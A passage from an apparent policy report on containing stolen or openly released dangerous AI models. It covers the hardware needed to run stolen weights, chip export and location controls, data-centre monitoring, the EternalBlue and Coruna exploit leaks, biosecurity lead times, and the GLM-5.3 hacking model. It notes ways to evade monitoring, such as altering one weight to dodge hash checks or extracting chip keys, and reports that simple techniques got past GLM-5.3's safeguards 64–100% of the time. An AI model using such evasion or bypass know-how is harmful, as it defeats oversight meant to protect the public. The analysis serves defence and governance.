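so the holder needs at least 13. The model also needs working memory for each conversation or task, and chips usually come in servers of eight, so two servers with 16 chips are a more realistic minimum. They leave 280 gigabytes for working memory. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip-hour, they cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use.

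Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A thief therefore needs roughly 1/6,000 to 1/600 as many chips as the developer used.

Compression further reduces the number of chips needed. At 8 bits per weight, a trillion weights take up a terabyte. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file but lowers the model's quality. The loss is often small at 4 bits and can be serious at 2. Newer chips also have more memory. The H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes.

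| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 250 GB | 4 | 2 |

These figures are minimums for the weights alone. Some developers already publish their models at 4 bits, which leaves less to gain from compressing them further. A holder willing to accept much slower answers can also keep part of a model in a computer's ordinary memory.

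Smaller models need far less hardware. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see how the models are used. These models are weaker than the best ones, but the cost of any given level of ability keeps falling, so a particular dangerous task will probably require less hardware over time.

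### Controls on chips and their users

Governments and cloud companies can act at several points between the chip factory and the running model. The table lists each control's status in American law and gives a rough judgement of whom it would stop.

| Control | Criminals and small groups | States | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | Few, since they can buy or rent elsewhere | Limits how many copies they can run | In force, tightened in November |
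| Location checks on chips | Few, if they rent chips that are where they should be | Makes smuggling harder | Bill before Congress |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Careless ones, and those who want a lot of computing power | Few with their own data centres | Conditions on some exports; bill for voluntary reports |
| Monitoring of what chips run | Those who use monitored data centres | Only those that accept inspection | Not part of these rules and bills |

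**Export licences.** The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which foreign buyers may have advanced American chips. In November 2026 it closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use such chips remotely in other countries. BIS (2026) says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm adds that exporters now also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology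 amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

These rules depend on where a company has its headquarters, so they would rarely apply to a criminal gang with a shell company in Europe. An earlier rule, from January 2025, required licences worldwide for certain chips, but BIS announced that May that it was rescinding the rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

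Export controls can't stop a large state from running a stolen model. China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, according to data cited by Gomes, and one copy needs only a couple of servers. China can also buy some chips legally. Conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026) allow licensed shipments of a given product to China and Macau, up to half the volume that goes to American users. Export controls could still affect how many copies China runs at once and how quickly it trains a successor.

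Smuggling weakens the rules further. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for more than 300 clusters of 16.

These controls also burden lawful users. A university in Brazil may now have to wait for a licence that it didn't need in October. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips, according to research cited by Gomes, who argues that restrictions deepen other countries' dependence on foreign providers.

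**Location checks.** The *Chip Security Act*, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check whether exported chips are where they should be. A company could use inspections, written statements or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip moved from Malaysia to Beijing can't pass as one still in Kuala Lumpur. The check fails if somebody extracts the key from the chip and puts it on a decoy machine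 in Malaysia.

People disagree about how ready location tracking built into chips is. Barnett and colleagues gave it their lowest rating in 2025. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on H100 chips. A basic location check seems feasible, but whether one could withstand a determined state is much less certain.

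The consequence of failing a location check matters as much as the check itself, and proposals differ on what it should be. Barnett's *The Closing Window* calls for chips that stop working unless they can prove their location. Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. The *Chip Security Act* is milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that a draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, a failed check would lead to a report to BIS.

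That version of the bill gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require the basic checks (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Stronger mechanisms might take about four years. Open-weight models currently catch up with closed ones on hacking in about four to seven months, so the bill would not help with a model stolen this winter, though it might help with one stolen in 2028. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which would give smugglers time to move chips back.

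Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December but may add it to the annual defence bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Republicans were seeking to attach chip restrictions to the defence bill after a spy scandal at Nvidia.

Tracking also makes buyers trust chips less. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote off switch (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Buyers who fear such features have a reason to prefer chips from elsewhere, which the American government could not control. A real off switch would also be a very valuable target for hackers.

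**Customer checks.** Anyone who has a lost copy but no chips has to rent them, and the cloud provider can ask who the customer is. The January conditions for exports to China already require the buyer to screen its customers and block unauthorised remote use. Two members of Congress introduced the *Cloud Security Act* in June 2026. It would let American cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, but the reports would be voluntary, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

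Identity checks should deter amateurs and leave investigators a trail, but a professional criminal can use a front company or somebody else's account. The attackers who reached Fireworks AI's development machines in October 2026 ran their own workload there, which no identity check on new customers would have stopped. An order for 16 chips is also too ordinary to attract attention, while an unknown company that suddenly wants 5,000 is easier to notice. Customer checks are therefore better at limiting large operations than at preventing small ones.

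They also burden everyone else. Researchers, journalists and small companies would have to show identity documents to rent machines, and some people without them would lose access. Gomes warns that strict rules push users towards offshore providers and private hardware, where nobody can monitor them. He thinks cheap access to monitored services would keep more people subject to the rules, but not those who are deliberately hiding.

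Barnett describes two ways to catch somebody running a dangerous model in a data centre. Monitors can look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that the chips run only approved models.

Looking for prohibited work means inspecting customers' work, which can include medical records and trade secrets. It also conflicts with confidential computing, because the encryption that protects a developer's weights on a rented machine would also hide a thief's use of stolen weights. Outside measurements, such as power use and network traffic, are less intrusive and may distinguish training from inference, but they probably can't show which model is running.

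A data centre could check which model a chip is running without reading the conversations. The chip would report a hash of the weights it has loaded, and the data centre would compare this with a list. If the list contained forbidden models, changing a single weight would change the hash and evade the check. Allowing only models on an approved list would prevent this, but it would also block every private or newly fine-tuned model until somebody approved it. Approving models would be a lot of work, since Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public ones by 2025.

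Barnett and colleagues consider monitoring of whole data centres technically ready, but give their lowest rating to monitoring built into chips and monitoring by software. CSIS says the draft *Chip Security Act* deferred more intrusive measures, such as chips that report their own use, to a later study.

### Can governments police small clusters?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that hardware controls can restrain training much better than the use of a finished model. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the largest data centres, which are relatively few. To stop people from running a dangerous model, authorities would have to find and monitor every cluster big enough to hold it. Inspectors would have 100 places to visit if a million chips were in 100 large data centres, but 62,500 if the same chips were in clusters of 16, many of which would be in universities and ordinary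 businesses. If compression or better methods let the model run on a single consumer chip, inspectors would have to consider private homes. Barnett concludes that not training such a model would cost far less than containing it.

This argument is hard to rebut when the holder needs only one copy. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would slow the spread of unmonitored clusters. But it would not recover chips that people already own, and it would make small organisations depend on large ones.

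Limits on computing power could still restrict how much harm someone with a lost copy can do. Gomes's remedies for large-scale misuse include caps on computing power for "unattested workloads", meaning jobs that no hardware check has verified. Barnett accepts a version of this argument, since some models become more capable when they work on a problem for longer. If dangerous results take enough computing, only large clusters may be able to produce them.

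Suppose two servers with 16 chips in total can run 50 hacking agents at once, and each agent needs a day per target. Whoever holds the copy could then attack 50 organisations a day. With 10,000 chips, they could attack 31,250. Limiting them to two servers therefore cuts the number of attacks by more than 99%, although 50 a day would still be a serious problem for the organisations attacked. Automated AI research should be easier to limit, because it needs chips for experiments as well as for running the model.

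By contrast, a group planning one attack with biological weapons may need only a few weeks of advice from a single copy, which can easily run on two servers. Cutting off the supply of more chips would make no difference, and preventing the attack would depend on other barriers, such as checks on DNA orders.

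## Can likely targets be protected in time?

A government that cannot recover a lost capability or stop its holder from using it can still protect the people and systems the holder might attack. The best-documented attempt came after the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost EternalBlue, its exploit for Microsoft Windows. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix a month before the exploit became public. Attackers still used EternalBlue to do billions of dollars of damage because many computer owners had not installed the fix.

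### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over a vulnerable machine remotely, without the user clicking on anything. Some NSA staff thought the tool so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, according to SC Magazine, but the agency kept it secret and went on using the tool to gather foreign intelligence.

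In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or when it got the files. In January 2017 it posted screenshots of a collection that included EternalBlue. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, points out that from then on the NSA had warning that every exploit in the collection could become public at any time.

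The exact date of the NSA's warning is not public, but The Hill, summarising a Washington Post report, places it after the leaks of August 2016. Microsoft cancelled its regular monthly security update in February 2017, possibly because of the warning. It released the fix on 14 March, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Microsoft Blames NSA for 'WannaCry' Cyber Extortion*.

| Date | Event | Days after the fix |
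|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers start publishing NSA tools | About 7 months before |
| January 2017 | They post screenshots showing EternalBlue | About 2 months before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the fix | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry attack | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya attack | 105 |

On the day of publication, many security experts thought no fix existed. Their test machines lacked the March patches, according to an anonymous commentator quoted by Fortune (2017).

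Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) complains that the NSA disclosed the flaw only once it could no longer keep the exploit from getting out. That appears to be right, and the agency's choice is easy to understand. Disclosing the flaw before the theft would have meant giving up a tool that the NSA thought nobody else had. Once the thieves had it too, the agency had much less to lose by disclosing the flaw, and doing so protected people from a known danger. But if the agency knew in August 2016 what was missing, an immediate warning could have given Windows users several more months to install a fix.

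### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It spread by itself between unpatched computers and infected more than 300,000. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. A British researcher stopped most of the spread within hours when he registered a web address that the program checked before running. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

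NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. The same two governments blamed Russia's military, whose hackers hid the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others on the same network, so one computer without the fix could expose a whole company, including the machines that had it.

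Warnings had gone out before either attack. The Department of Homeland Security began what an official called an "aggressive awareness campaign" shortly after Microsoft released the fix, according to Fortune. But a former Pentagon cybersecurity official complained that no top government official had emphasised how serious the flaw was. Officials could not easily explain the urgency without discussing a stolen American weapon.

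At least 300,000 machines were still unpatched after 59 days, since WannaCry infected that many without reaching every vulnerable one. Almost all the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the March fix was available. Owners of Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, got a free fix only after WannaCry struck. Shen (2019), in *Microsoft sounded alarm two years ago about NSA hacking tool*, reports that many American school systems had still not installed the patch two years later. Shen also repeats a New York Times report that EternalBlue played a part in the 2019 ransomware attack on the city of Baltimore, but a Maryland congressman said the NSA had told him there was no evidence of that.

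More time before the exploit was published would have helped some of these owners far more than others. Suppose 10% of owners never install fixes, and among the other 90%, half of those still exposed install them each month. The exposed share after two months is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1, or about 33%. After six months it is 11%, and after a year it is still 10%. The first few months of delay therefore protect many owners, but further delay protects almost none unless somebody pays to replace the machines that nobody is updating.

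### Exploits sold from inside Trenchant

The NSA warned Microsoft, but it is unclear whether anyone warned the makers of the software affected by a more recent theft. Peter Williams was an executive and later general manager at Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the American government and close allies. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The broker, Operation Zero, advertises the Russian government as a customer.

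Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that Williams copied the files to a portable drive, moved them to a personal computer and removed anything that could identify him or the company. His first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, and one in December 2023 promised $2 million.

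In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. It dismissed another employee, who denies stealing anything, and Williams kept selling. In June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the case, he agreed to sell another exploit for $500,000. He confessed that August. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, as MeriTalk reported. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* that the court ordered him in May to pay his former employers $10 million. A developer that loses its model weights should also check the person running the investigation.

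By then the tools had spread. American officials say Operation Zero resold some of them to at least one unauthorised user, and Williams had noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold.

The Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes the eight tools as zero-day exploits, which target flaws that have no patch. Neither the Justice Department nor Zetter reports that anyone told the companies whose software was vulnerable. Officials may have told them privately. They may also have hesitated, because Trenchant's customers included intelligence services that were presumably still using the exploits, and a fix would have ended their access as well as Russia's.

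### Is the Coruna iPhone kit connected?

In March 2026 Google described a kit for breaking into iPhones that its makers had apparently named Coruna. Its 23 exploits form five chains, each of which can give an attacker full control of a phone that opens a web page. The kit works on versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three groups of users in 2025. A customer of a surveillance company had it in February, and by the summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency.

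The evidence that Trenchant made at least part of Coruna is fairly good. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees familiar with the company's iPhone tools said so anonymously. A founder of the security company iVerify told Wired that the code resembles modules that others have publicly attributed to the US government. Google found extensive comments in native English. Kaspersky's *Coruna* does not name a maker, but it concludes that one of the exploits is an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company discovered on its own employees' phones.

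Kaspersky's analysis also gives evidence about how the kit got out. Two of Coruna's exploits date from after the discovery of Triangulation, and they share a code base with the older ones. Someone who had only captured the Triangulation code from a victim's phone would not have had these two, so the kit more likely came from someone with access to the developers' files, or from a customer who had received them.

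Williams had such access, and his sales, from 2022 to 2025, fall in the right period. He sold to a Russian broker, and a suspected Russian group later used the kit. But the court records do not identify the eight components, and Google is unsure how the kit spread. Schneier calls the link to Williams speculation. The link is plausible, but another employee, a customer or a second broker could equally have been the source.

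The Coruna kit, whoever leaked it, is another example of how long a fixed flaw can stay useful to attackers. Apple had repaired the flaws in current software before Google first saw the kit in use. But some older iPhones cannot run that software, and they received four of the fixes only on 11 March 2026, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 15.8.7 and iPadOS 15.8.7* (2026). Newer phones had been able to get one of the four more than two years earlier, on 22 January 2024. The update for older phones came eight days after Google's report, which suggests Apple could have provided it much sooner.

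Criminals were still using Coruna in November 2026. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that buys online advertisements and attacks vulnerable iPhones as soon as their owners open the advertised page. Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 web domains to the operation and found that it targeted over 47 countries. The operators choose among four exploit kits based on the phone's iOS version, and a note in their code describes one of the newer kits as filling the gap after Coruna. Owners who can't update, or haven't, can turn on Lockdown Mode, a restrictive iPhone setting. Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* says this setting protects against these attacks even on old software.

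### What could an AI developer disclose?

A government that has lost an exploit can disclose the one flaw it uses, but a developer that has lost a model has no single flaw to report. The closest equivalent is the first-week search in which the developer runs its own copy on widely used software and reports the flaws. This protects a target only if the search is nearly complete. Suppose the thief's copy finds ten usable flaws in a hospital's software, and the developer has already found and fixed each one with a probability of 80%, independently. The chance that at least one still works is

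1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. If the developer's search caught 99% of the flaws, the chance would fall to about 10%. A thief may also have less computing power than the developer and find fewer flaws, which helps the hospital. The developer can improve the odds further by lending the model to the people who maintain the software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, since they know where to look and can write the fixes.

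The developer can also share records of how the model behaves during test attacks. Security companies could use them to recognise an intrusion. Google did something similar when it published the web addresses and file hashes it had linked to Coruna and added the malicious sites to the list its browser blocks. A thief can change how the model behaves, so these records quickly become less useful. But sharing them takes little effort, and they may help in the weeks before fixes are ready.

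If a model helps with biological weapons, its developer could privately tell DNA companies which methods the model suggests for getting an order past their checks. Researchers led by Microsoft did something similar after they found that AI tools could redesign the genetic code for dangerous proteins so that the companies' screening software missed it. They treated this like a zero-day flaw and worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing the finding in *Science* in October 2025. After the fix, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

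### Using the time before a capability spreads

Defenders who start preparing only after a theft have already lost time. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that they should start when a developer first demonstrates the dangerous capability. Toner calls the period between that demonstration and wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do.

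The essay responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner objects that a government can monitor the few organisations that train the most advanced models of the day, because those models will always need a great deal of computing power, but that a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, needs less every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

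*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides protective measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker. Defence reduces the chance that an attack succeeds once it happens. Remedy limits the damage from an attack that succeeds. For attacks on infrastructure, the paper's examples include agreements between countries on bringing attackers to justice, AI-assisted cyberdefence and plans for rapid repair.

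The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 show why avoidance, defence and remedy are all worth having. Avoidance did little, since the United States charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry but could not arrest him. Defence worked for people who had installed the fix. Remedy saved the shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's largest victims, which reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk managed this partly because a power cut had disconnected a server in Ghana that held the only surviving copy of some essential network data. A planned offline backup would have preserved that data without relying on chance.

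The effects of measures at different points multiply. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy halves the damage from each successful attack, total damage falls by seven-eighths. None of these measures requires knowing who holds the model or whether it came from a theft, a leak or a competitor.

Toner names several weaknesses of adaptation. The buffer may be too short, infrastructure companies may be very hard to reform, and a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also prefer resilience to nonproliferation, but they expect restrictions to give defenders at most a few months. That fits recent evidence that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on hacking. A theft before release could leave most defenders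 with no buffer.

Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured by the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have long worked on a scale that no human could match, and anyone could download them. Software became safer because defenders adopted them widely and had better access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is reasonable for companies with security teams but weaker for schools and small hospitals, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational change. They also think the American government has underinvested in resilience because resilience requires many agencies and legislatures to cooperate, while the executive can restrict AI companies with a single decision.

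The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Toner supports limited delays because they lengthen the buffer, and says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two. Once a capability has escaped, the dispute is mostly moot, because only adaptation can protect people from it, though restrictions might still delay the next model.

### Why biology takes longer

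In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, Adler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's tests for such capabilities, took this as a warning that a similarly capable model with public weights could soon follow. He noted that DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's preview and had published the weights.

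An attacker needs more than advice from a model. Kapoor and Narayanan point to materials, equipment and the practical skill that people learn only by working in a laboratory. Adler accepts that materials may be a bigger obstacle than Anthropic believed, but doesn't think anyone should count on it. The disagreement matters less for defence than for forecasting, because several protective measures make the steps after getting advice harder.

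**Screening DNA orders.** Laboratories routinely order custom DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it. The company can screen each order by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. Software for this already exists, so a company could probably start screening within weeks or months.

An attacker needs only one DNA seller that screens orders badly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in a test. Voluntary screening by the most careful companies therefore protects people much less than their market share implies.

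Governments have been slow to require screening. Toner's suggestions include rules like those in President Biden's executive order on AI, but the framework that followed in 2024 covered only purchases made with federal research money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they had not published a new version by the end of the year. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025, and two American senators introduced a bill with a similar aim in early 2026, but such legislation usually takes a year or more to pass and longer to take effect.

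Hospitals may not recognise a new disease until many people are ill. Laboratories can look for it earlier by sequencing the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner has 1/64 as many infections. A city can begin sampling within months, but a network that covers most large airports and cities would take years of steady funding. Sampling helps only if officials act on an early and uncertain signal.

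**Stockpiles.** Governments can buy masks and other protective equipment without knowing which pathogen they will face. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Such a gap is much easier to fill in a quiet year than when every country is trying to buy at once. Governments also stockpile against a few known threats. The United States stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, which would make the virus a much less attractive weapon against Americans, though not against countries without such a stock.

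**Vaccines.** Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost eleven months later. That was a record, and it depended on years of earlier research into related viruses. An international programme now aims for 100 days, which would still allow 20 doublings at the rate above if nothing else slowed the outbreak. Manufacturing and distributing billions of doses takes even longer. Toner therefore suggests investing in vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and in factories that can expand production quickly.

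The table compares rough lead times for these measures and for software.

| Measure | Time until it is available | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a known software flaw | Days to weeks | Installation, which can take years |
| Screening at one DNA company | Weeks to months | Persuading or compelling the other sellers |
| Early detection in many cities | Years | Funding and trained staff |
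| A large stock of masks | Months to years | Factory capacity and budgets |
| Vaccine against a new virus | About 11 months in 2020 | Trials, manufacturing and distribution |

A buffer of four to seven months is long enough to fix software flaws and improve screening at cooperative companies. It is too short for most other protective measures, so governments would have to start on those before any developer demonstrates the capability. Most of these measures also protect against natural outbreaks, so a government that puts them in place too early has not wasted its money.

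### Removing whole classes of software flaw

Programmers can rewrite software to make certain kinds of attack impossible, an advantage that biology lacks. Testing alone can't show that they have succeeded, because even a small function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that the program has a stated property for every input. A second, much simpler program then checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

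Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs that would have made the proof impossible.

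Proofs of this kind address the weakness of bug lists. If a library provably has no memory errors (cases where a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory), a stolen model cannot find one that the developer missed. Memory errors are also among the most useful flaws to attackers. EternalBlue relied on one, as did the Coruna exploits, whose fixes Apple extended to older iPhones in March 2026.

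These proofs offer narrow guarantees. One result covers only single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, and only inputs up to a set size. A proof also doesn't cover unstated properties or faults in the underlying hardware. It would not have stopped NotPetya from logging in to patched machines with stolen passwords.

Verified software also has to reach the machines that need it. Developers can add it to new phones, browsers and servers fairly quickly, starting with the components that handle data from untrusted sources. But verifying a newer version of Windows does not protect a hospital scanner that depends on a ten-year-old one. Until the hospital can afford to replace the scanner, its practical option is to disconnect the scanner from the internet and keep it on a separate network from the office computers.

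## What has happened since advanced hacking ability became downloadable?

Since about the end of August 2026, anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3, a model that can turn software flaws into working exploits without human help. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, lawfully published the weights. Even so, the release is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on an escaped AI capability, because criminals can use the model and Z.ai can't withdraw it. In some ways it was milder than a theft, since defenders had two weeks' notice and got the same model. But Z.ai made the model available to everyone at once, while a thief might have kept it private for a while.

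### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. It funded their use with $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model's hacking skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, not from training on security tasks, so other developers who improve their coding models may produce the same skill.

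Anthropic had some reason to be cautious. Its earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the company repeated the experiment. Sceptics nevertheless thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

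Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. It is unclear how many have been fixed, and users will have installed only some of those fixes.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Selected partners could use the model in the meantime. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote an AI governance researcher in Beijing who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions. It can enforce that restriction on its own servers, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the published weights.

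Z.ai's main argument for publishing was that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. The argument has some force, since Hugging Face had needed an earlier Z.ai model in July when closed models refused to analyse its attackers' logs. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. But it has a commercial reason to publish too, because low cost and the freedom to modify the weights attract many customers to Chinese models.

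The table gives some of the scores that Z.ai reported, with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 for comparison.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some improvement, since Axios reports that it trained the model on cyber tasks to improve its ability to find vulnerabilities. The card also says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from further training. Anyone with the weights of GLM-5.2, enough chips and a similar training method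 could in principle have produced a comparable model, even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3.

On 6 September, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 over the previous month. That count includes repeat downloads, so the number of people who downloaded it was lower. By then, users had also uploaded 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

### Testing GLM-5.3

CAISI, the American government centre, published its assessment on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI's index gives a somewhat longer lag.

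Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time, so the test doesn't show that either model was better. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that defenders could also benefit.

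Anthropic's conclusions about Z.ai's safeguards deserve some suspicion because the two companies compete and Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed, would gain from restrictions on open-weight models. But Epoch AI's researchers found much the same when they ran attacks through several companies that host GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, and got no refusals. The safeguards matter mainly for these hosted versions.

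Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai claims a similar improvement.

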